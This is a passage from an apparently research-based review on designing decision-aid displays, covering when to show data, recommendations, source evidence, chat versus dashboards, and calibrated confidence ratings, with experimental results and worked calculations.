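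The two options also need the same scale, so that the operator can compare them at a glance. In the headwind mission, the correct times are 34 minutes for the aerial vehicle and 30 for the ground vehicle. If software fitted each bar to its own axis, with 34 on a scale up to 60 and 30 on a scale up to 40, the aerial vehicle's bar would fill 57% of its axis and the ground vehicle's 75%, so the slower vehicle would look faster. This would clearly mislead people, although none of the experiments described here tested it.

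Highlighting needs similar care. In the headwind mission, the Recommender would draw its green outline around the aerial vehicle's bars for time and fuel, and the table would label that vehicle "Better" on both. The outline would therefore draw attention to the time score, which is wrong. In the 2023 experiment, the outline appeared only on the high-transparency display, so it may have contributed to the faster decisions and may also have made bad advice more persuasive. A designer can reduce this risk by using one colour for reported data and another for the aid's conclusions, and by leaving the outline off any score that omits a reported factor.

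## Choosing when to show the data so that operators use it

A good layout makes the data easy to reach, but operators may still not open them or may miss their meaning. Whether operators use the data also depends on when the data appear and what operators have to do with them.

### Looking without taking it in

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded which data people opened before they accepted a diagnosis. Fifty-six engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a part failed, such as a valve or a sensor, they had to find the cause and order the right repair. Three groups of 14 had an aid that named the cause, and a fourth had none.

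The tank levels, flow rates and history graphs stayed hidden until a participant clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough to check most diagnoses. The experimenters warned participants that the aid was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 people with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 people found the true cause of the same fault, so the readings contained enough information to diagnose it.

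Of the 18, eleven had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, and seven had opened only some. People who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while people who missed it spent about as long as usual. They seem to have opened the readings without taking in what was on the screen.

But a click shows only that a reading was visible, so these people may have noticed the contradiction and trusted the aid anyway. To find out, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as a participant accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown.

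Eleven participants accepted the wrong diagnosis, five of them after opening all the necessary readings. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said nitrogen flow had been normal, as the diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. The fifth remembered all the contradictory readings but could not give a clear reason for following the aid. Of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, only four had similar trouble remembering.

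Four people is a small sample, and they may have misremembered the readings to fit a diagnosis they had just accepted. But the two experiments show that opening the data is a poor measure of whether someone checked the diagnosis. Someone using only the click records would conclude that 16 of the 29 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had checked it fully.

Operators may not use the readings even if they are always on the screen. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake.

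Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish people who follow an aid without consulting contrary evidence from people who follow it despite knowing of that evidence. The four students with faulty recall don't clearly belong to either group, because they had consulted the evidence but apparently didn't know what it showed. Easier access helps people who don't look at the data, but those who look without taking it in need a reason to work with it. For example, the screen could prompt the operator to enter the nitrogen flow next to the flow that the diagnosis predicts. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend adding this general kind of friction, although none of the experiments described here tested that design.

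### What makes people check

People check more when a mistake would cost them more. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) let participants use a calculator to verify an aid's choice of uncrewed vehicle, but charged them for using it. On missions with higher financial risk, participants verified the advice more often, rejected more of the wrong advice, and reported a higher workload.

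By contrast, participants given a more transparent display verified less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. Loft and colleagues regard the drop as a benefit, and it would be one if the display let people see what they would otherwise have had to calculate. If the display only made the advice look sound, the drop would be a bad sign. Unchanged accuracy fits both explanations, because people could have accepted both more good advice and more bad advice.

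Operators also check less thoroughly when a check takes more effort. In the first life-support experiment, participants completed about 98% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough, but 91% for the hardest faults, where they also had to adjust the system and watch how it responded. One version of the aid carried out all the steps for managing a fault once the participant confirmed its diagnosis. People with that version were the most likely to skip the adjustments, but they were no more likely than the others to follow the wrong diagnosis.

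### Data with a recommendation, or without one

Most of the displays tested so far show the data and the recommendation together. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled six experiments with the vehicle display, including two new ones. On average, the fuller display raised the hit rate and sped up correct decisions, but it did not raise the correct rejection rate. It also made people more inclined to accept the advice.

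One possible reason is that a recommendation gives people an answer before they look at anything else. If so, removing it might make them use the data more carefully. Gegoff and colleagues tested this in their 2025 experiment. Each of the 142 students completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. The recommendation was right on 82.5% of missions. As in the earlier vehicle experiments, everyone had the map. Two of the three groups also saw the aid's calculated scores, which were sometimes wrong, and judged after each mission whether the aid's information was accurate.

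| Measure | With a recommendation | Without a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right vehicle | 89% | 85% |
| Correctly judged whether the information was accurate | 93% | 94% |
| Time to reach a correct decision | 16.1 seconds | 17.4 seconds |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 61.5 | 58.5 |

All four differences were statistically significant, but the one for judging the information was less than one mission in 60. The experimenters asked for that judgement every time, which probably encouraged everyone to look. In ordinary work, where nobody asks, a recommendation might reduce scrutiny more.

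People clearly chose better with the aid's recommendation than without it, even though the aid alone was right slightly less often than people alone. This was possible because people and the aid made mistakes on different missions.

The aid's calculated scores improved people's choices when shown with a recommendation, but not when shown alone. This is only weak evidence that designers should always include a recommendation, because Gegoff and colleagues found no significant difference between the scores' benefit with a recommendation and their benefit without one (p = 0.28).

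Leaving out the recommendation makes most sense when operators do about as well with the data alone, or when wrong advice is especially harmful, as in the icing experiment.

### Data before a recommendation

A designer can also keep the recommendation but delay it. In the storm mission, the operator would first work out from the map that the aerial vehicle needs 34 minutes and the ground vehicle 26, and choose the ground vehicle. The Recommender's choice of the aerial vehicle would appear only after that. The operator would find the conflict hard to overlook, having just chosen the other vehicle.

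The benefit depends on how well the operator resolves disagreements with the aid. Suppose a person alone is right 85% of the time and an aid 82.5%, as in the 2025 experiment, and suppose their errors are independent. With two options, they agree on about 73% of missions and are right on 96% of those. The operator has to look again at the other 27%. If the operator settles 70% of those correctly, overall accuracy is about 89%, the same as participants achieved when they saw everything at once. If the operator settles 80% correctly, it is about 92%.

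Real people and aids probably make errors on the same missions more often than this assumes. More errors would then go unnoticed because the two agree, and the gain would be smaller.

There is little direct evidence on this arrangement. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that people rely less blindly on AI advice if they have to make an initial decision before seeing it. In the first of the two new experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, participants saw the weights and hazards but not the vehicles' scores in the six seconds before the recommendation appeared, so they could not work out an answer in advance.

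The fuller display had helped people tell good advice from bad in earlier experiments, but it did not in that one. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that the preview may have weakened the display's effect. They also mixed the two displays at random within a block of missions, which could have made it harder for people to get used to either. Since every participant had the preview, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

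Deciding first also means the operator does the whole task and then compares the result with the aid's, so the aid may improve accuracy but no longer saves time.

### Data on request

Showing data only on request keeps the screen clear and lets operators choose when to check. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students. Participants could switch from the simple vehicle display to the fuller one, with no delay and little extra clutter.

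Participants chose the fuller display on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Use varied widely between people. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 students never asked for the fuller display and 12 always did. Having the choice did not make people more accurate than always or never having the fuller display, and in the first experiment it also raised their workload.

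Participants asked for more information when a mission looked hard. In the first experiment, they rated the difficulty of those missions at 5.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.9 for missions on which they kept the simple display. But a mission's difficulty is a poor guide to whether the aid is wrong. A mission with one storm on the map and 80% of the weight on travel time looks easy, yet the Recommender may still have missed the storm.

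Participants chose the fuller display on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, which was not a significant difference. Yet the experiment used the same kind of financial incentive that had increased checking in the study by Loft and colleagues. The results may differ because the calculator let people test the advice, whereas the fuller display mostly gave them more of the aid's own reasoning.

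An operator who asks for the data in 40% of cases, regardless of whether the aid is wrong, can catch at most about 40% of the errors that only those data reveal. People can do much better. The life-support readings were also available only on request, and participants opened about 93% of the ones they needed. They had learned which readings to use for each fault, and the experimenters had told them to check.

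Operators with a "more data" button therefore also need a cue for when to press it, such as a written procedure, a warning that two sources disagree, or a label showing that the aid has low confidence. Training can also lead operators to check more often.

### Source evidence and written explanations

Aids built on language models make these choices harder. The Recommender has only a handful of inputs for each mission, but a model that summarises a patient's history may have processed 400 pages of notes. No screen can show all of them beside the answer, so something has to select the relevant parts, often the model itself. The answer also comes in fluent prose, which can sound just as convincing when it has no sound basis.

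A display can support such an answer with source evidence or with an explanation that the model writes. Source evidence is material that exists independently of the model, such as a passage quoted from a document and linked to its page. An explanation is new text about why the answer is right.

If an aid recommends amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, the source evidence might include a line from a 2019 clinic note that reads "rash after penicillin". A doctor who sees that line can open the note, ask the patient about it and choose another drug. An explanation might instead state that the patient's allergy history raises no concerns. That statement doesn't point the doctor to any record, and a model could write it without having retrieved the clinic note. Even an explanation of the model's steps is more generated text, not a log of the calculation behind the recommendation.

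A model can quote accurately from three documents and leave out a fourth that contradicts them. Quotations also cannot prove that something is absent from the record, so if the answer is "no known allergies", the display should list the documents the software searched and any it failed to open. Ordinary software can compile this list and confirm that each quotation appears in its source.

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, compared the two kinds of support in a fact-checking task. Raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. Its verdicts were correct for 60% of them, a lower rate than people achieved without it.

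One group of raters had no help, and nine other groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table shows how often raters in three of these groups were right when the fact-checker's verdict was correct and when it was wrong.

| What raters saw | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the fact-checker | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
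| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

Showing raters search results and selected quotations helped when the fact-checker was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. A wrong verdict can come from good evidence, so some raters may have read the quotations and drawn a better conclusion. When the display also included the model's reasoning and verdicts, raters followed the fact-checker more often whether it was right or wrong, despite several warnings that the material could be misleading. Search results without the quotations made no difference, perhaps because raters ignored them.

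Only one of the nine kinds of help, search results with quotations, significantly improved overall accuracy on these sentences (p = 0.023). With nine comparisons, one result of that size could fairly easily arise by chance, so the finding needs to be replicated. In a later round, raters from the same pool had become better at the task, and the quotations no longer helped them. A display with the reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores made them significantly less accurate than having no help.

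The results also come from cases where the fact-checker was often wrong. If raters behaved the same way with a fact-checker that was right 95% of the time, they would be right in about 79% of cases with quotations alone. With the reasoning and verdicts, they would be right in at least 82%, even if they missed every error it made. They would be right in 95% if they simply accepted every verdict. Showing only evidence is therefore most useful when an aid is often wrong, or when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

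### Chat and dashboards

Many of these aids answer questions in a chat window. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tested how the chat format affects checking. The 57 participants, who all had some experience with AI, reviewed alerts from a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. The system was right about 14 of 20 alerts.

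One group saw only the detector's verdict. A second had a dashboard that explained the verdict, for example by showing which measurements had influenced it most. The third could ask a chatbot that summarised the same explanations in prose. Participants recorded a judgement before and after using the interface.

| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a correct first judgement when the detector was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
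| Gave up a wrong first judgement when the detector was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Agreed with the detector | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |

People were more accurate with either interface than with the verdict alone, but mostly because they agreed with the detector more often. People using the chatbot did barely better than the 70% they would have scored by accepting every verdict. They nearly always gave up a correct judgement when the detector contradicted it.

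Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a coherent written answer makes people more likely to accept advice without inspecting the evidence. This is plausible, but each group had only 19 people, and the statistical tests compared all three groups at once, so they don't establish that the chatbot was worse than the dashboard. The dashboard had the same problem to a lesser degree, even though its explanations came from calculations on the detector itself. The results are also a reason not to rely too much on an initial decision, since a persuasive explanation can still lead people to abandon a correct one.

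Chat may work better for finding data than for justifying a verdict. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, gave 134 industrial managers either a chatbot or a dashboard for the same factory data. The managers completed three increasingly complex tasks. Their overall accuracy scores were 0.756 out of 1 with the chatbot and 0.730 with the dashboard, which was not a significant difference.

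The chatbot was most useful for the simplest task, which took people 81 seconds on average, compared with 118 on the dashboard. The hardest task took 380 seconds with the chatbot and 339 with the dashboard, although that difference could be due to chance. People also found the chatbot less demanding, but this advantage shrank after the first task, probably because a dashboard keeps several figures in view, while a chat user has to remember them or scroll back. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so growing familiarity with the dashboard could also explain part of the change.

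The study did not measure whether managers caught the chatbot's mistakes, so it shows more about finding information than about checking it. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining chat with a graphical overview and evidence users can verify. For the antibiotic aid, this could mean a chat window beside a fixed panel with the patient's allergies, recent test results and quoted notes. The panel should take the allergies and test results directly from the record, so they appear even if the chatbot leaves them out.

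Both studies used language models that are now old, GPT-4o for the factory data and Llama 3.1 for the drone alerts. Stronger models would probably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones wouldn't necessarily be easier to notice.

### A rule for choosing

No experiment described here compared all four arrangements on the same task, so any rule for choosing among them is a starting point for trials. A designer can first consider the time available, then weigh the stakes against the effort of checking.

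If operators have too little time to read the data, none of the four arrangements helps, and the team needs a safe default action instead.

If there is time, the designer can estimate what a check is worth. With the same symbols as in the break-even calculation, the average saving per case is

(1 − *r*)*kM* − *rfD* − *C*,

where *C* is the cost of the operator's time, in the same units as *M* and *D*. The share of errors caught, *k*, has to come from people using the actual arrangement. If operators open the data for half of the aid's errors and recognise the problem in 60% of those, *k* is 30%, however clearly the data show all of them.

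The same approach can show whether to delay the recommendation. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, and accepting a wrong recommendation wastes an hour. If having operators decide before they see the recommendation raises the share of errors they catch from 60% to 75%, and they overturn no more correct advice than before, it saves an average of 0.1 × 0.15 × 60 minutes, or 54 seconds, per case. The delay is worthwhile if it adds less than 54 seconds to each decision, or less than nine minutes if accepting a wrong recommendation wastes ten hours.

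| Time available | Stakes and cost of checking | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Too little to read the data | Any | A safe default action, with the data saved for later review |
| Enough for a short check | A check usually costs more than it saves | Data on request, with a signal for the cases that need a check |
| Enough for a short check | A check usually saves more than it costs | Data with the recommendation, and a comparison for the operator to complete |
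| Enough to decide without the aid | Catching more errors is worth the extra time | Data before the recommendation |
| Enough to decide without the aid | Trials show that the recommendation adds little or does harm | Data without a recommendation |

One aid may need more than one of these arrangements. The antibiotic aid could show its recommendation and the quoted notes together for a mild infection in a healthy adult. For a patient with several allergies and failing kidneys, it could show the notes and test results first, and its recommendation only after the doctor has entered a choice.

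## Showing how reliable the aid is

Operators who can call up the underlying data need a cue for when to do so. One possible cue is a statement of how reliable the aid is, which can take several forms.

| Form | Example | What it can help the operator decide |
|---|---|---|
| One overall figure | "Right in 80% of missions" | Whether to check this aid at all |
| Figures by condition | "Right on all clear routes, wrong in all storms" | In which conditions to check |
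| Confidence for each case | "60% confident in this recommendation" | Which cases to check |
| Alarm with several levels | Amber for a possible conflict, red for a likely one | Which events to deal with first |

An overall figure is the easiest to produce, but it is the same for every case, so it can't separate clear routes from storms.

Giving a separate figure for each condition solves this problem if the operator can recognise the condition and the designer has tested enough cases of each one. Suppose a trial includes 20 missions in storms and the aid gets 16 of them right. Its measured reliability in storms is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. If the designer splits the storms into day and night, each figure will be based on even fewer missions.

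The designer can also tell operators which kind of error the aid tends to make. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021), people who knew that a target-recognition aid tended to give false alarms trusted it more than people who didn't (p = 0.04), though more trust is an improvement only if the aid is reliable enough to justify it.

### Calibration

A confidence rating is calibrated if it matches how often the aid is right. For example, the aid should be right in 90% of the cases it marks 90%. A designer can test this by grouping past cases by their rating and working out what share the aid got right in each group.

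In the second experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, students steered a ship past another ship with an aid that recommended turning left or right, and half of them also saw the aid's confidence ratings. The experimenters set the ratings and the aid's errors in advance.

| Confidence shown | Turn recommendations | Share that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 65–69% | 12 | 59% |
| 70–74% | 11 | 73% |
| 75–80% | 9 | 100% |

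These ratings put the three groups in the right order, but they were too high for the hardest problems and much too low for the easiest.

To be useful, an aid's reliability ratings must be well calibrated, and they must also differ between cases where the aid is likely to be right and cases where it is likely to be wrong. An aid that is right 75% of the time could mark every case "75%" and be perfectly calibrated, but the operator would not learn which cases to check.

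Confirming that an aid is well calibrated takes many cases. If it is right in 45 of 50 cases where it reports 90% confidence, its true reliability for such cases could plausibly be from 78% to 97%. If it is right in 360 of 400, the range narrows to about 87% to 93%.

*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) defines trust calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the system can do, and distinguishes it from reliance, the act of depending on the system. An operator may judge an aid's reliability accurately and still accept wrong recommendations or reject correct ones.

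### Why most alarms for a rare event can be false

A single reliability figure is especially misleading when an aid looks for something rare. Suppose a conflict detector gives an alarm for 99% of the pairs of aircraft that are on course for a conflict, and for only 1% of the pairs that will pass safely. If one pair in 1,000 is on course for a conflict, 100,000 pairs will produce these results:

| | On course for a conflict (100 pairs) | Will pass safely (99,900 pairs) |
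|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 999 |
| No alarm | 1 | 98,901 |

The detector is right about 99% of the pairs, yet only 99 of its 1,098 alarms are real, or 9%. The safe pairs are so numerous that even 1% of them far outnumber the conflicts. In general, if a share *b* of cases are real events, and the detector gives an alarm for a share *h* of the real events and a share *f* of the other cases, the share of alarms that are real is

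*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Laboratory experiments usually hide this problem by making the event common. In Wickens and Colcombe's study, about half of the aircraft were on course for a conflict, and in the experiment with more false alarms, about 70% of the alarms were real. If only 1% of the aircraft had been on course for a conflict, about 2% of the same detector's alarms would have been real. Wickens and Colcombe note that well over half of alarms may be false in some real air traffic control systems.

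A controller who knows only that the detector is "99% reliable" will expect nearly every alarm to be real, and may decide after ten false ones that the detector has broken down. Knowing that about one alarm in 11 is real and that the detector misses about one conflict in 100 would be more useful, because it would give the controller a reason to check an alarm instead of obeying or dismissing it.

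### Instructor pilots with an icing aid

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested confidence information with 30 instructor pilots. Each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, using a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Fifteen pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other 15 saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

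Pilots who were shown updated confidence information had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if it wasn't working. This is some of the best evidence for confidence information, because the participants were professionals and the study measured how well they flew.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes a drawback of the display. Pilots commonly reported that they always rejected low-confidence advice, even though 25% of it was correct. High-confidence advice was correct 89% of the time.

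Given those figures, the habit of rejecting low-confidence advice made sense for a pilot who had no time to check it. If there are two options, always rejecting the advice leads to the right choice in 75% of cases, compared with 25% for always accepting it. But the pilot then also rejects the 25 in every 100 recommendations that are correct. To recognize some of these, the pilot needs evidence about the ice itself, such as how the aircraft responds to the controls.

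A designer should also ask why an aid would give advice that is usually wrong. If there are only two options and the aid's recommendation is right 25% of the time, the other option is right 75% of the time, so the aid could recommend that one instead. With more than two options, it may be better to withhold the advice and show operators the data.

### Confidence labels in the vehicle task

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested confidence labels on the uninhabited-vehicle task, in which the fuller display had raised the hit rate. Sixty-seven students saw the labels and 64 did not. The labels were exactly calibrated. In each block of 100 missions, the Recommender was right on 45 of the 50 marked "highly confident" (90%) and 30 of the 50 marked "somewhat confident" (60%).

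The labels made no overall difference. The hit rate was 89% with them and 88% without, and both groups rejected about 72% or 73% of the wrong recommendations. Sensitivity (d′) was 1.98 with the labels and 1.99 without. Speed, workload, trust and usability did not differ significantly either.

The students did not ignore the labels, however. Those who saw them behaved differently depending on which label appeared.

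| Measure | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 87% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Time to reach a correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in sensitivity. Students were more inclined to accept the Recommender's advice when it was highly confident and less inclined when it was somewhat confident, but they did not get better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Across all the missions, the changes roughly cancelled out.

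On missions marked "somewhat confident", students rejected 74% of the wrong recommendations with the simple display and 75% with the fuller one. The experimenters had expected students to catch more errors with the fuller display, because the low confidence rating would make them study it more closely.

### What the labels can add

The same design shows how much a perfect checker could gain from the labels. Suppose there are 100 missions, half marked 60% and half marked 90%, and the operator has time to check 50. Each check reveals the right vehicle, and the operator accepts the advice on unchecked missions.

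| What the operator checks | Right when checked | Right when accepted unchecked | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 75 of 100 | 75% |
| The 50 missions marked 90% | 50 | 30 of 50 | 80% |
| A random 50 missions | 50 | 37.5 of 50 | 87.5% |
| The 50 missions marked 60% | 50 | 45 of 50 | 95% |

The last three rows have the same number of checks, but the number of errors caught ranges from 5 to 20. The labels help by directing the operator to the missions where most of the errors are.

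Real checks are less reliable. The operator in the break-even example catches 60% of errors and overturns 5% of correct advice. Checking a random half of the missions would raise this operator's accuracy from 75% to about 81%, and checking the low-confidence half would raise it to 85.5%. Checking every mission would take twice as much work and raise accuracy only to about 86%.

If the operator has no data to check, the labels don't help in this task, because accepting every recommendation is best at both 60% and 90%. A label can change the best choice between two options only if it gives a reliability below 50%, as in the icing experiment, or if one kind of error is worse than the other. For example, if accepting a wrong recommendation is four times as bad as rejecting a right one, the operator should accept at 90% but reject at 60%, even without data.

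The students in the experiment had both the data and enough time to check all of it. They could spend up to 25 seconds on a mission, took about 11 on average, and had no other task to do. They therefore had little need to know where to look first.

Their results also suggest that they checked too much when confidence was high. The rates in the table imply that they chose the right vehicle on about 88% of the missions marked "highly confident", where accepting every recommendation would have given 90%. On the missions marked "somewhat confident", they chose correctly about 82% of the time, compared with 60% if they had accepted every recommendation. Accepting all of the high-confidence advice would have raised their overall accuracy by only about one percentage point, but it would have freed them from checking half of the missions, which matters when an operator has other work to do.

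### Confidence ratings for a ship's navigator

In the ship experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, 56 students each received 32 recommendations to turn, of which 24 were right. Those who saw confidence ratings followed 76% of the right recommendations and 61% of the wrong ones, compared with 75% and 51% for those who didn't. The difference for wrong recommendations could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.27). The ratings did not affect how far apart the ships passed or how much students trusted the aid.

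Students relied on the aid less when the problem was hard, whether or not they saw the ratings. They followed 81% of the recommendations on the easiest problems, 73% on the middle ones and 64% on the hardest. They could see when two ships would pass very close to each other, and they got feedback on the result after each trial. The ratings followed the same pattern, so students may have learned little from them that they hadn't already noticed.

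The poor calibration may also have hidden a benefit of showing reliability. The displayed ratings ranged from 65% to 80%, while the aid's actual reliability ranged from 59% to 100%. On the easiest problems, the aid was always right but its displayed rating was between 75% and 80%, and students rejected about one in five of its recommendations. A rating close to 100% would have given them a reason to accept them.

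The experiment therefore shows that this set of ratings didn't help, but it is weaker evidence about well-calibrated ratings. With about 28 people per group and eight wrong recommendations per person, it could also have missed a moderate effect on how often people caught errors.

### More detail about a very reliable aid

Operators may fail to use even an accurate and detailed rating. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked people to judge whether images made of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. An aid that was right 93% of the time gave its answer before each image appeared. In two of the three experiments, it also gave the strength of its evidence, as in "Orange 2.14".

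People were right about 84% of the time without the aid and about 90% with it, whether or not they saw the strength of the evidence. They would have reached 93% by accepting every answer. They could have done better still by combining the aid's evidence with their own. If two judges make independent errors, the best possible combination has a sensitivity of

√(d′₁² + d′₂²).

The aid's d′ was 3 and a typical person's was about 2, so the combination could have reached about 3.6, or roughly 96% correct.

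Nobody could expect people to do that calculation in their heads, but Bartlett and McCarley suggest that participants could have gained some of the benefit by accepting the aid's answer when its number was high and otherwise trusting their own eyes. Participants apparently did not do this either, perhaps to avoid the effort of reading and remembering the number.

The number was also hard to interpret. Given how the experimenters generated it, a value of 0.5 meant that the aid had about an 82% chance of being right, and 2.14 meant about 99.8%. Participants learned only that a higher number was better. However, a later study by the same researchers, *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019), suggests that this was not the main obstacle. It compared raw values, likelihood ratios, confidence ratings, words, and words combined with a graphic. Performance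 was similar with every format and well below the best possible.

Other experiments have found the same reluctance to depend on good aids. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) tested the earlier results further with another 93% reliable aid, which helped people find knives in X-ray images of luggage. The 127 participants in *Leaving money on the table* fell furthest short of the best possible performance when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) describes a similar problem, in which a person and an alarm together often do worse than the alarm alone.

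For a highly reliable aid, a confidence rating would help most by persuading operators to stop overruling the aid when it is almost certainly right. These experiments give little reason to expect that showing operators a number will be enough to do this.

### Alarms with several levels

An alarm with several levels is a coarse kind of confidence rating. It could help with the rare-event problem by separating the alarms that are probably real from the rest. Suppose the conflict detector's 1,098 alarms were split like this:

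| Level | Alarms | Real conflicts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 110 | 80 | 73% |
| Amber | 988 | 19 | 2% |

A controller could act on a red alarm at once and check an amber one when time allows. The controller still couldn't ignore the amber alarms, since they include almost a fifth of the conflicts.

Wickens and Colcombe compared two-level and three-level alarms in their traffic-display experiments, with 12 student pilots in each. The three-level alarm added a middle warning, an amber border or the words "traffic traffic", for aircraft that would pass close to the three-mile limit. The extra level brought no general benefit. In the experiment with equal numbers of misses and false alarms, pilots did worse at tracking with three levels. In the experiment with more false alarms, the extra level lowered accuracy when tracking was difficult.

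The way the alarms were divided may explain much of this.

| Experiment | Two-level alarm: share of alarms that were real | Three-level alarm: top level | Three-level alarm: middle level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal misses and false alarms | 36 of 46 (78%) | 30 of 37 (81%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| More false alarms than misses | 42 of 58 (72%) | 30 of 42 (71%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

The top-level alert was hardly more reliable than the ordinary alarm, so pilots had no better reason to act on it without checking. Middle-level alerts were correct about half the time, so pilots had to check those too. The three-level version also interrupted them more often, with 58 alerts instead of 46 in one experiment and 62 instead of 58 in the other.

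Some studies have found that graded alarms and cues help. Wickens and Colcombe cite a 1988 experiment by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz in which a graded alarm improved people's responses to it when they had a difficult second task. They also cite a 2002 study by St. John and Manes in which graded cues made people more accurate at a search task. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites further positive results from Wiczorek and Manzey, and suggests that graded alarms may help mainly when people have another task to do and little time to verify each alert.

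A second task can't be the whole explanation, because the student pilots had one and did not benefit. A designer should first work out how many alarms each level will produce and how many of those will be real. If operators would respond the same way to two levels, the distinction only gives them more to interpret.

### Words, numbers and trends

Operators have to know what a rating measures, whatever its format. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) had 41 students look for enemy targets in simulated radar images, each shown for one second. An aid then showed a rating of 25%, 50% or 75%, as a number on a coloured bar. The rating was the chance that the image contained a target, so 25% was a good reason to answer "no target". In the vehicle task, a rating of 25% would mean that the recommendation was probably wrong. Labelling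 the rating "chance of a target" rather than "confidence" would avoid this confusion.

The students used the ratings sensibly. With clear images, they reported a target in 77% of the images rated 75%, 52% of those rated 50%, and 34% of those rated 25%. Higher ratings also led to more false reports. The students reported a target in 63% of the target-free images rated 75%, but in only 26% of those rated 25%. Spain and Bliss compare this increase to automation bias, but some increase is reasonable because a person who can't tell from the image should answer "target" when the chance of one is 75%.

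The larger problem is that the students seem to have done worse by using their own judgement than they would have by simply following the ratings. Their answers imply that they were right about 70% of the time on clear images rated either 75% or 25%. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always answered "target" to the high rating and "no target" to the low one.

Marketing language can also change how people respond to the same rating. Half of the students read that the aid was highly advanced, and the others read that it was obsolete, although its ratings were equally accurate. With poor images rated 50%, students who thought the aid was advanced reported a target in 15.7 of 24 images, compared with 12.8 for those who thought it was obsolete.

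Words such as "somewhat confident" are quick to read, but people may disagree about what they mean. The vehicle experiment avoided this by teaching students the percentage behind each label. Numbers make the aid's claims easier to test, because anyone with the records can check whether the aid was right in 90% of the cases it marked 90%. A display could use both, as in "somewhat confident (60%)". Bartlett and McCarley found similar performance with every format they tried, so a designer should choose one that operators understand and not expect the choice of format to make operators much more accurate.

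A trend display also shows how the aid's confidence has changed over time. A rating of 80% might deserve more attention if it was 98% a minute ago than if it has been steady all day, because a sudden drop suggests something has changed. The icing display included a trend, which may have helped pilots realise their first response was wrong. But McGuirl and Sarter compared the whole display with a single overall figure, so we can't separate the effect of the trend from that of the current rating. A trend is of little use when each case is new, as in the vehicle task, because the aid's confidence on one mission is no guide to the next.

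### When the rating itself is wrong

When operators use reliability ratings to choose which cases to check, inaccurate ratings can lead them away from the errors. Suppose the aid's reliability on the cases marked 90% falls to 60%, perhaps because it now works in weather its designers never tested. An operator who perfectly checks only the cases marked 60% will be right 80% of the time instead of 95%. Checking a random half of the cases would also give 80%, so the labels no longer help. If the aid's reliability had stayed the same but the two labels were swapped by mistake, the operator would still be right 80% of the time, while random checks would give 87.5%.

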